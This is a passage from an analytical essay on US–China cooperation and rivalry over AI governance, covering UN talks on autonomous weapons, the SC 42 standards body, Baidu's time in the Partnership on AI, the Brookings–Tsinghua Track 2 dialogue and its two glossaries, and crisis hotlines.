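| Is new law needed? | Yes, to ban the use of weapons with the five characteristics | No, voluntary measures are enough |
| Should governments stop developing such weapons? | No | No |
| What role should people have? | "Human control" | "Human judgment" |
| Which weapons matter most? | A very narrow group | A broad group, including weapons that choose their own specific targets |
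| Who decides how to carry out the rules? | Each country, for "acceptable" weapons | Each country |

China proposed a strict rule that would cover almost no weapons, while the United States proposed loose rules that would cover many. Neither country would have had to cancel a weapon it was likely to build. By 2022 the two positions were compatible on paper. According to Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, American delegates acknowledged that their proposal could coexist with the "two-tier" approach, under which governments would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

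### Why the group produced no treaty

The review conference of December 2021 was the best opportunity for progress. The expert group met for 20 days that year, more than ever before. Its Belgian chair proposed that governments first adopt a political declaration and then work toward an "instrument" to regulate autonomous weapons, but did not specify whether it would be binding. India, Turkey and the United States objected that the draft declaration went too far. Russia rejected the whole plan and wanted to renew the group's old mandate. Delegates agreed on only a few paragraphs, and the conference gave the group another ten days in 2022.

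Accounts of who was to blame differ. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* singled out Russia and the United States. Bruun reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle. These accounts mostly concern different questions. The United States opposed the negotiations on binding rules that Human Rights Watch wanted, while Russia also blocked weaker conclusions that the United States might have accepted after some editing.

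None of them puts most of the blame on China. Bruun even lists China among the supporters of a binding instrument. That is accurate but makes China's position sound more ambitious than it was, because most of the others on the list wanted one that covered many more weapons.

The war in Ukraine made agreement harder still. The group's first session of 2022 began less than two weeks after Russia's invasion, and delegates spent two of its five days arguing about whether they could meet. In July Russia, sometimes with support from Cuba and India, used up much of the time on procedural questions, such as whether campaign groups could take part. The only recommendation to survive was that delegates "intensify" their consideration of the proposals in 2023.

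Differences between the United States and China therefore explain very little of the failure. Russia could have blocked the result even if the two had fully agreed. The United States also did not refuse to negotiate because of China. Britain, France, Israel and Russia also rejected new law in 2018, and the United States was no more willing to accept a treaty proposed by Austria than one proposed by China.

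Rivalry may have had an indirect effect. Kania thought it unsurprising that major militaries hesitated to limit their own development while potential adversaries were seeking an advantage, and China was the adversary that most concerned the Pentagon. If the United States and China had trusted each other more, they might also have jointly pressed Russia or supported talks elsewhere. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin noted that a treaty outside the UN group would need a "champion state", and that none of the militarily advanced powers wanted to start a separate process. But the consensus rule gave both powers another reason to stay in the UN group, because it let them block rules they disliked. In a late November paper, China (2025) still called the 1981 convention "the most appropriate forum".

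### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way to build, describe or test a product. Companies adopt standards mostly so that their products work together and sell abroad, but a shared method for testing AI systems would also help engineers in different countries compare how reliable those systems are.

The main international body for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee on information technology (JTC 1) run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 1 decided to set up SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. According to JTC 1, the subcommittee's work includes testing, AI governance, and ethical and societal concerns.

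Americans held the main administrative posts, with Wael William Diab as chair and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) running the secretariat, but the subcommittee first met in Beijing. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives the dates as April 18 to 20, 2018. This was less than a week after the Chinese delegation in Geneva had made its call for a ban, and just as the trade war was beginning. By January 2019, SC 42 had 22 full members, including the United States and China, according to Diab (2019). ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027.

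The standards work was regular and had a permanent staff, which the G20 did not have. But it wasn't a channel between governments, because the US standards body, ANSI, is a private nonprofit, although its Chinese counterpart is a state agency, and company engineers do much of the work.

American policy interfered with standards work in May 2019, when the Commerce Department restricted sales and technology transfers to Huawei. People who write standards have to share technical details, and American companies were unsure whether they needed an export license to do so in meetings with Huawei's engineers. Some companies held back, while Huawei could keep promoting its own proposals. In June 2020 the department amended the rule to let companies release certain technology to Huawei without a license when developing standards. It extended similar treatment to the other Chinese companies on its blacklist,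 which included several AI firms, only in September 2022.

This is one of the clearest cases of rivalry disrupting technical cooperation, though the disruption was accidental and probably affected telecoms standards more than SC 42. Rivalry also helped to restore cooperation, since Washington changed the rule because American companies were losing influence over standards, not to be friendlier to Huawei. It later returned to UNESCO for a similar reason.

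### Joint research on AI safety

American and Chinese researchers co-author more papers than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China remained the United States' largest foreign research partner after 2017, even as the rivalry worsened.

Bucknall and colleagues looked at papers by researchers at American organizations and recorded the country of any foreign organization a co-author worked for. A paper with co-authors in Beijing and London counted once for China and once for Britain. A paper by an American and a Chinese citizen who both worked at Stanford would count as having no foreign author. The figures therefore include some papers that were not mainly American–Chinese projects, and leave out collaboration with Chinese scientists who had moved to the United States. Bucknall and colleagues excluded 2023 and 2024 because their data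 for those years were incomplete.

China's first place is also weak evidence of whether rivalry reduced collaboration. China was producing much more AI research than before, so joint papers might have increased even faster in a friendlier period. And China led only among American safety papers with a foreign author, which were a minority.

Even so, these papers are good evidence that rivalry did not stop researchers from sharing ideas about safety. They could work together because one of them had useful expertise, without their governments having to agree on anything. In most cases they intended to publish the results anyway, so secrecy was less of a problem for them than for the PLA.

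### The Beijing AI Principles

Some Chinese researchers also worried publicly about more advanced AI. On May 25, 2019, three days after the OECD adopted its principles, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Zeng Yi, who later spoke at UNESCO's forum in Bangkok, led the drafting. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text the day it was released.

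Most of it concerns familiar subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs, but one clause headed "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. These terms roughly mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks and AI that far exceeds them. Neither the G20 principles nor the eight principles that the Chinese government's expert committee published that June included such a clause. Another clause calls for cooperation across countries and fields to avoid a "malicious AI race".

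The clause on long-term risk shows that prominent Chinese institutions were willing to endorse a concern that was still unusual in government. It doesn't show that they did much about it, since it only encourages research and assigns nobody to carry it out. The named endorsers were all Chinese, so the clause was not cooperation with the United States. But it was evidence that American researchers who worried about advanced AI could find people in Beijing who had at least endorsed studying the same problem.

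### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

Companies had their own forum, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded to work out good practices with academics and ethics experts. In October 2018 it admitted its first Chinese member, Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine. Its director, Terah Lyons, called the decision "an important step toward building a truly global partnership", according to CNN (2018). Baidu joined during the trade war, while China was blocking some other members' services.

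No other Chinese company had joined by the time Baidu left in 2020. Knight reported in *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* that Baidu had cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressures. According to IndiaAI, Lyons gave the same explanation and said Baidu hoped to rejoin in 2021. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal.

*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI* reports that outside experts thought tension between the US and China was a more important reason for Baidu's departure than the cost of membership. According to the article, membership cost companies an estimated few hundred thousand dollars. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so a $300,000 fee would have been about one dollar in every 50,000.

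So Baidu could easily have afforded to stay. That does not prove that politics drove it out, because a company cutting costs may drop even a cheap membership if it finds it useless. There is no public evidence that either government told Baidu to leave. But worsening relations probably made membership less useful, since Baidu had less chance of doing business with the American members and more reason to worry about how its presence looked at home. Rivalry was probably part of the reason Baidu left, but the loss for AI safety was small, because the Partnership dealt largely with subjects such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and Baidu was a member for less than two years.

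### Which forums dealt with AI risk?

Only the UN group brought officials from both governments together to discuss a serious military risk, but its 11 principles were mostly about protecting civilians and obeying the law of war. They don't cover the risk of an AI failure starting a war between two nuclear powers, although China raised escalation in its 2021 paper. Joint safety research dealt with risk more directly, but on a technical level, and the researchers had no say over what governments or companies did with the results. SC 42 could contribute to safety through testing standards, while Baidu's membership in the Partnership did little more than keep people in contact.

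The official forum thus produced statements of position, while people without official authority shared technical knowledge. A bilateral channel might have combined authority with expertise, for instance by having officers and engineers compare how they tested a system before using it. Rivalry could explain why nobody managed this, but a friendlier relationship with China would not necessarily have produced firmer commitments. The United States and its allies had no such rivalry among themselves, and they still preferred voluntary principles when they made their joint proposal in Geneva.

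## What did the unofficial dialogues achieve?

In unofficial talks, American and Chinese experts compared views on how AI weapons fail and how people can keep control of them. The best documented is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It began in October 2019 and had run for 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

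By 2022 the participants had found workable ways to discuss very sensitive subjects, and they had agreed on some broad principles. But their governments had already accepted most of those principles at the UN, and there is little sign that the Americans learned how the PLA tested its systems.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

The idea came up at the World Peace Forum, a security conference that Tsinghua hosts in Beijing. On July 9, 2019, less than two months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, CISS held a session there on AI, which Fu Ying moderated. According to CISS, Tom Stefanick of Brookings doubted that AI would change most military systems in the foreseeable future. Gregory Allen, who later described the Pentagon's failed requests to the PLA, compared AI to electricity, which caused many fires and accidents until people put serious effort into making it safe.

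After the session, Brookings asked Fu whether the two institutions could hold a US–China dialogue on AI and national security, Xiao Qian recalled at Brookings's 2025 event. Chris Meserole said there that people in both capitals had been talking about an arms race, and that he and his American colleagues worried each country would misread what the other was building. They chose a bilateral format because they thought the norms against nuclear proliferation had started between the superpowers and then spread to other countries.

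Two private organizations paid for the dialogue: the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest set up. Fu and John Allen chaired the talks. Ryan Hass of Brookings came to lead the American team. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, led the Chinese team at first, but by October 2021 Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology was leading it, according to CISS. The Chinese military therefore had people in these talks even though it would not discuss AI with the Pentagon.

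The teams first met in Beijing on October 23, 2019. They held the second round in Munich on February 14, 2020, alongside the city's annual security conference. The talks then moved online because of the pandemic. CISS (2020), an account written that week, dated the third round October 26 to 27, 2020, though later CISS pages give October 31. Three more online rounds followed, in April 2021, October 2021 and April 2022.

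Later descriptions leave out the Beijing meeting. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) said the teams had met in "neutral countries", and Xiao and Zhu's *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024) referred to "third countries". Of the first six rounds, only the one in Munich fits these descriptions. The teams probably made a practice of meeting on neutral ground later, once travel was possible again and relations were worse.

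The participants kept their findings confidential until December 17, 2020, when Fu and John Allen published their essays in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. The secrecy wasn't total, since CISS's account of the third round is dated October 30. Meserole thought that working in private reduced the pressure on participants and helped them trust each other. He also gave some credit to the dinners and side conversations at the first two rounds, which helped participants get to know each other before they had to switch to video.

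### Memos, scenarios and mixed teams

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood various topics. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about failure modes, the typical ways AI systems go wrong.

If American planners believe the PLA doesn't know how badly an image-recognition system can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, they will expect the PLA to deploy such systems early. Some will then argue that the United States can't spend years testing its own. Chinese planners can make the same argument about the Americans. Both sides would then test less than they should, because each thinks the other is ignorant of the problem. An exchange of memos can correct this if each side sees that the other knows about it.

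Meserole believed that the memos had helped to rebut people who wanted to rush AI into military use. They may have, but they directly showed only that the experts who took part understood AI's failures. A PLA commander under pressure to deploy a new weapon might not have understood them, or might have deployed it anyway.

The teams then worked on four topics, which Fu and Allen list:

- off-limits targets, including whether there should be "AI-free zones" where nobody may use AI-enabled weapons;
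- proportionality and human oversight, meaning how to keep an attack from doing excessive harm or escalating a conflict by accident;
- off-limits data, meaning limits on what data may train a weapon, and on tampering with another country's data;
- norm-building, meaning what the two countries should do to develop international rules.

The data topic was the most original. Corrupting the data used to train a weapon may cause it to mistake a civilian target for a military one. The teams asked whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data in this way. A state wants its enemy's weapons to miss, but it has very little interest in making them hit hospitals, which might well be its own. An agreement against tampering that endangers civilians could therefore suit both sides, although neither could easily check that the other was keeping it.

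Chinese experts suggested a "traffic light" rule for data, which would prohibit AI-enabled weapons from attacking civilian targets and restrict them to fully identified military ones (CISS, 2020). They also proposed grading weapons by how autonomous they are. Fu's essay gives five levels, closely resembling the scales engineers use for self-driving cars: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Grading would let countries set out what people must do at each level, so that a rule for a fully automated weapon need not apply to a missile that merely steers itself.

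Fu did not explain where one level ends and the next begins, or which levels countries should forbid. There is no sign that the American team adopted the scale. In April 2024, Xiao and Zhu still listed classifying weapons by autonomy and intelligence as something to explore.

As the dialogue went on, the teams relied more on imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of them. They began as short cases, and the first set included one about AI and nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and found that it was. Other cases concerned AI-generated disinformation and conventional weapons that went off by accident. Xiao and Zhu mention scenarios set in space and the deep ocean, and say the teams needed invented cases because there were so few real ones.

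Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, which let participants discuss a malfunction without defending their own armed forces. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices were informative because each side tended to write about what it feared most. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese also played war games on the same team and had to work out how to keep an AI mistake in a conventional war from escalating.

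These games showed clearly that both sides feared accidents. That was partly by design, as Schneider acknowledged, since the scenarios were about dangers that the two countries share. The games reveal little about the harder case of whether either military would give up a weapon that gives it a real advantage because it acts without waiting for a person.

### Two meanings of human control

At the fifth round, in October 2021, the teams began comparing definitions of military AI terms, and this work became the dialogue's main written product. According to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese team first listed 64 terms and the American team 42, and by February 2023 they had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. They did not discuss the first six definitions until February 2024, so the phrase may mean only that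 they had agreed on which terms to define. Both sides published glossaries in August 2024.

"Meaningful human control" is a good example of what participants in the dialogues learned. People often use the phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, and almost everyone supports the idea.

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the American experts' definition of human control of a weapon, which has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and trainers have prepared its operators, so that control is effective. The Chinese definition, in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), requires people to confirm what the weapon is doing at "critical mission points",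 such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

A commander might have good evidence that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, and send in a well-tested drone that picks a ship and attacks it without human approval. This would probably meet the American definition, because the commander made an informed decision and the weapon was reliable, but it would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the target before the strike.

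In a second case, an operator approves a new target every few seconds, with no chance to check any of them. A person has confirmed every strike, so the system arguably meets the Chinese definition. It clearly fails the American one, because the operator doesn't know enough to judge whether the attacks are lawful.

Two governments could therefore both promise meaningful human control, keep the promise as they understood it, and still sincerely accuse each other of cheating. Neither glossary is official, which makes the problem worse. The Chinese experts note that the phrase isn't an official military term in China, and the Americans took their definition from a think-tank paper because the Pentagon prefers "human judgment".

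The entries for "autonomous weapons" differ in a more basic way. The Americans use the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. The Chinese experts mostly reproduce their government's 2022 working paper, which argues for banning "unacceptable" weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Their entry therefore describes China's preferred policy without clearly defining which weapons are autonomous.

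Another Chinese entry, on transparency, is relevant to the PLA's secrecy. It defines transparency as letting people understand how an AI system makes decisions, but adds that it "shall not be harmful to national interests". The American entry has no such exception, though the Pentagon keeps secrets too. If an American asked for transparency about Chinese testing, the Chinese experts' definition would already include a reason to refuse.

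Accounts differ on whether the two sides agreed on the glossary. Forrest called it a "common glossary", and Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* says it created a "shared vocabulary". Xiao and Zhu write of "consensus on 25 terms", but acknowledge that the sides still disagreed about how autonomy differs from intelligence. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* said there was still no mutually agreed glossary, which is correct because the two teams published separate definitions of the same terms.

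The teams deliberately produced two glossaries instead of one. Brookings said they had not looked for the lowest common denominator, and Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said they wanted to find out why their definitions differed. This seems like the right choice. A single definition vague enough for both sides to sign would have hidden the disagreement, much as the G20's reference to "democratic values" did. But two glossaries can't serve as the text of an agreement, and someone would still have to negotiate that text.

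### What the two teams had agreed by 2022

In December 2020 John Allen reported that both teams had affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm. He said they also affirmed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking.

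The first two points added little to the UN group's guiding principles, which both governments had accepted in November 2019. The wording on oversight was also loose enough to fit either government's policy.

The teams agreed that machine-learning systems often fail in ways that people don't expect or understand, and that both countries needed better testing and more research on systems that can explain their results. They also worried that AI could speed up a conflict until people lost control of it. These more specific concerns went beyond the UN principles and related more closely to the danger of accidental war, but they didn't commit anyone to fixing the problems.

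The Chinese and American accounts of what they had agreed don't entirely match. CISS reported after the third round that participants generally wanted the two countries to set up a mechanism for managing AI-related crises, and wanted people to supervise an AI system throughout its decision-making. John Allen's summary two months later mentioned neither point. Fu wrote that both sides thought countries should prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", which Allen also did not mention. Read literally, this would have banned all such systems, since no software in 2020 understood responsibility. Translation may explain some of the difference, but each side may also have reported as agreed what it most wanted to hear.

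Neither side reported agreement on particular off-limits targets or kinds of data, although these were two of the four topics. CISS said only that participants widely felt some restrictions were necessary.

In the sixth round, on April 7, 2022, the teams took up more practical questions. They discussed testing standards and used scenarios to look for confidence-building measures. CISS (2022) reports their conclusion that consensus on rules for using autonomous weapons would be the basis for discussing such measures. This was discouraging, since confidence-building measures are useful mainly because rivals can adopt them before settling their larger disagreements. The American and Soviet navies, for example, agreed on how to avoid collisions despite many other disagreements. If the United States and China had to agree on rules for autonomous weapons first, measures such as a hotline might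 be delayed for a very long time.

The dialogue's best-known result first appears in the record in April 2024, when Brookings wrote that the two teams had a common understanding that people, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November. Brookings did not say when the teams reached this understanding. They probably had not reached it by early 2021, because the NSCAI reported in March 2021 that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that China would make such a promise. They may have reached it in 2022, but without a date, the understanding is weak evidence of what unofficial talks achieved before 2023.

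The early rounds also had little to do with the risk that an advanced AI system escapes its developers' control. The glossaries had no entry on catastrophic risk until March 2025, and none on loss of control until January 2026. Even then, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) noted that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition of "loss of control".

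### Other unofficial dialogues

Unofficial talks on AI began before the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. According to CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), experts from the two countries began discussing the risks of AI in 2014, three years before China published its national AI plan. Rivalry may have prompted later talks, but some people were interested in talking before the rivalry became intense.

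A second series on military AI began around the same time as the Brookings talks or a little earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, joined it in about 2020. He and another former senior official, who asked not to be named, described the series to a reporter before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that, according to the unnamed official, someone suggested AI as a topic for the series in about 2018.

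One of its exercises was about two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The government responsible says that the attack was unintended and that the algorithm made a mistake. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it. In a tense relationship, the other side would assume the attack was deliberate, and the government could not prove otherwise unless it had done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness beforehand.

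According to the unnamed official, this was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had come to discuss broad principles and now saw that they needed detail. A Chinese participant might describe it differently, but the lesson is sound and would apply equally to the United States. It also led the group to consider how to handle accidents. Neither country would let the other investigate an accident in its forces, so the group tried to write standards for how each should investigate its own accidents and keep a faulty weapon out of service until it is fixed.

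The talks were sometimes uncomfortable. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant said that a weapon needed to be 75% safe. The Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable, and the participant answered, perhaps as a joke, "Yeah, what's the cost of that? One dead American?"

When Shanahan joined, the participants were drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. This may well have been the project that produced the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's draft code for AI-enabled military systems. The centre, a Geneva-based mediation organization, wrote that code after two years of consultation. The people it consulted included former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials and weapons designers from China and the United States, along with experts from Europe and Latin America. Some had attended the UN talks on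 autonomous weapons, and the organizers wanted to see what they would accept when they weren't bound by their governments' public positions. The centre's short notice, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, says that experts thought restrictions like those in the code could make accidents and escalation less likely. It doesn't say that any military adopted them.

After the code, the Thailand group turned to testing. In December 2024 American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a list of 22 recommended practices, which CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes. The list is very likely this group's work, because it also recommends standards for investigating serious incidents. It recommends that militaries test a system in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, and identify in advance the errors that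 could be catastrophic. It is the most detailed text from these talks, but the experts worked on it for nearly two years, so they started no earlier than about the end of 2022 and did most of the work after ChatGPT's release.

A third series, run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund, brings together former officials, scholars and people from industry to discuss the digital economy. The eighth round was in October 2025, which suggests that the series began in about 2018 if it met once a year. The group records its conclusions in joint texts such as the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Its subjects include semiconductors, so the series overlaps more with the trade dispute than with accidents or weapons.

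### Did rivalry help or hurt the talks?

Participants say the rivalry both prompted the dialogues and hindered them. Meserole explained the Brookings dialogue as a response to tension, low trust and talk of an arms race. With a milder rivalry, Brookings would have had less reason to propose it, and the funders less reason to pay for it. But Xiao said that geopolitical tension had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited", and that each new round of sanctions made it harder to meet.

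US–China tensions seem to have had a small effect on how often the teams met. The first six rounds were about six months apart on average. The next three, which ran from April 2022 to February 2024, were about seven and a half months apart. That period included Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the October 2022 chip controls and the Chinese balloon's flight over the United States. The unofficial dialogue held up much better than several official military channels, which China suspended during the same period.

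It's harder to tell whether rivalry made the discussions shallower. The glossaries took almost three years, but agreeing on military vocabulary may just be slow. Xiao noted that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, three of which are close allies, took ten years of difficult talks to produce their 2022 glossary of nuclear terms.

Some of the obstacles would probably exist even in a much friendlier relationship. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a later paper by members of both teams, Sisson looked for a way to decide which AI dangers the two governments should address first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that AI will cause a military crisis. As rough substitutes, she suggested counting the scenarios that people can foresee or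 starting with the systems closest to deployment.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who later led the American team, wrote in the same paper that a drone with AI looks much like a drone without it. A government that wanted to prove what its drones could do would have to let outsiders look inside them, which could expose weaknesses and help spies. Kahl still recommended that the two countries exchange principles for testing AI and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms. The recommendations are sensible, but the teams had discussed testing and confidence-building measures in April 2022, and years later these ideas were still only proposals.

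### Can unofficial experts speak for the PLA?

The unofficial dialogues can't make policy, and the participants don't claim otherwise. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass said he had heard skepticism about Track 2 talks both in government and afterward. His colleague David Edelman, also a former official, replied that such talks produce ideas and not policies. He said officials don't have time for a 100-hour dialogue or a 50-page study, but they can use the results or deny any connection to them.

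This is a fair defense of Track 2 as a source of ideas, but it doesn't answer the objection about military AI, where the main problem was that the PLA would not explain what it did. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that countries can't send credible signals about military AI unless the people who make policy for it and use it take part in the talks. The argument is about official international talks, but it applies even more strongly to unofficial ones. The Pentagon can't rely on a professor's assurance that the PLA tests its systems carefully, even though the professor may be right.

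The Chinese participants did have ties to their government. Besides Zhu Qichao, CISS's glossary group included a second professor from the PLA's technology university and two retired senior colonels who had worked at its National Defense University. CISS also lists "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Xiao and Zhu add that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments, which made the dialogue somewhat closer to Track 1.5 than its name suggests. American participants in the Thailand series met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterward.

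Information probably did reach the PLA. The unnamed American in the Thailand series assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, and didn't mind, because the Americans wanted the PLA to hear what they said. Much less information seems to have come back from the Chinese side. In 2025, after 11 rounds of the Brookings dialogue, Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI and that "we're still waiting" for the Chinese equivalent.

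This imbalance may have made official talks less attractive to the PLA. If PLA researchers could hear American thinking at a Tsinghua meeting without disclosing anything official, the PLA had less to gain from accepting the Pentagon's requests. There is no evidence that the PLA reasoned this way about AI, but some Chinese participants in the earlier nuclear dialogue had treated the success of unofficial talks as a reason not to hold official ones.

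Most of the favorable assessments come from people who took part in the talks or paid for them. Xiao believed that the Brookings dialogue had met its original aims and built trust among the experts. Edelman said it rested on "mutual interest" rather than trust, at least between the governments. Hass said that progress was "jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing. One commentary on China-US Focus, a website that promotes exchange between the two countries, expected the most productive talks on military AI to remain unofficial, and particularly valued simulated conflicts. Nobody outside the talks seems to have compared what officials believed before and after them.

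The NSCAI took the unofficial talks as a hint of official Chinese interest, which is the clearest sign that the talks reached policymakers before 2023. That reading was probably too hopeful, given the PLA's refusals.

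## What was lost without an official channel?

No AI accident between the United States and China before 2023 is publicly known to have escalated for lack of an official channel, so the possible losses are harder to see. The two sides may have missed a way to explain an accident, knowledge of how the PLA tests its systems, officials who know their counterparts, agreed terms, and a chance to limit military AI before armies came to depend on it. Some of these gaps are documented, while others are guesses about what talks would have produced.

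### A false warning of an American attack

Gregory Allen imagined an accident in which a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reports an American attack. His scenario is a good test of what a channel could do. Suppose the two militaries had a notification channel, with duty officers who could reach each other at any hour and an agreement to give notice of events the other side might misread. Suppose also that the PLA uses machine learning to detect missile launches in radar and satellite data, and that during a dispute over Taiwan the system mistakes an American test launch for an attack.

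| Step | What the channel could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA tests the system, months earlier | The two sides could compare how such systems fail | The PLA could still test badly or hide the results |
| The United States prepares a missile test | Chinese operators could learn the date and place in advance | A notice could look like cover for a real attack |
| The system reports an attack | Nothing | The error has already happened |
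| Chinese officers check the warning | They could ask what the Americans had launched | A bare denial proves little, since an attacker would also deny it |
| China's leaders decide whether to strike | A quick answer could give them a reason to wait | It could not add to the time before a missile would land |
| American satellites see Chinese forces go on alert | China could explain that it was checking a false alarm | The Americans might not believe it |
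| Both sides look for the cause | China could say what went wrong and what it had fixed | The PLA could keep the system in use and explain nothing |

The danger is the short time between the warning and the decision. A missile fired from the United States would take about half an hour to reach China, and one from a submarine could take much less. In that time, Chinese officers would have to doubt the warning, reach the Americans and get the answer to their leaders. Xiao (2026) also warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments may have too little time to tell a technical failure from an attack.

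The content of the Americans' message would matter as much as its speed. If they gave the test missile's launch site, time and target, Chinese officers could compare these with their own radar data. Advance notice is more dependable still, because nobody has to answer a telephone during the crisis.

But neither measure requires an AI channel. The Americans proposed advance notice of missile tests in the 2023 nuclear talks, and a failure would lead to the same urgent call whether it occurred in a radar or a neural network. An AI channel would mainly have let the two sides discuss beforehand how AI systems fail. That discussion would have given an American officer some reason to believe a report that Chinese software had made a mistake. The fictional crisis between Green-Land and Blue-Land suggested that nobody would believe such a report without that preparation.

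The two countries lacked this protection, but they probably had little need of it before 2023. In the December 2020 essays by Fu and John Allen, Allen described most AI-enabled weapons as "relatively immature" and not yet widely deployed. It is also unclear whether the PLA was using AI for early warning. The 2026 agreement on an incident channel may eventually fill part of the gap. In mid-November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

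### Would anyone have answered the telephone?

Skeptics can point to the hotlines the two countries already had. The countries set up a link between their presidents in 1998, one between their defense ministries in 2008, and the space link in 2015. According to Chen's *A Crisis in Communication* (2023), Bill Clinton used the presidential line in 1998 to ask Jiang Zemin to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The record is much worse in crises between the two countries themselves. Chen lists three in which American officials failed to reach their counterparts: the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the collision of an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, and the Taiwan crisis of August 2022.

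The defense line was also slow by design. Under the 2008 agreement, when one side asks for a call, the other has at least 48 hours to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The two can talk sooner. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, recalled of the hotline, "No one answered. It just rang." It took about 24 hours for the two militaries to talk. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said the Chinese answered test calls and holiday greetings, but when a call involved anything sensitive, they said they would check with their leaders.

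China followed this pattern when it refused to take Austin's call after the balloon incident in February 2023. Its defense ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Chinese officers have little freedom to speak without instructions, and Beijing suspects Washington of using hotlines to avoid the consequences of its own provocations. Michael Green, who advised two presidents on Asia, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese military "has never been interested in these channels". The commentary *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) judged an AI incidents hotline to be "of questionable value" for this reason.

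The war scare of autumn 2020 shows that the two militaries could talk when Beijing was afraid. A military source told the South China Morning Post that the PLA worried that Washington was trying to goad it into retaliating. On October 30, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. They spoke again on January 8, 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, this time at China's request, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Milley later told the Senate his message had been "We are not going to attack you".

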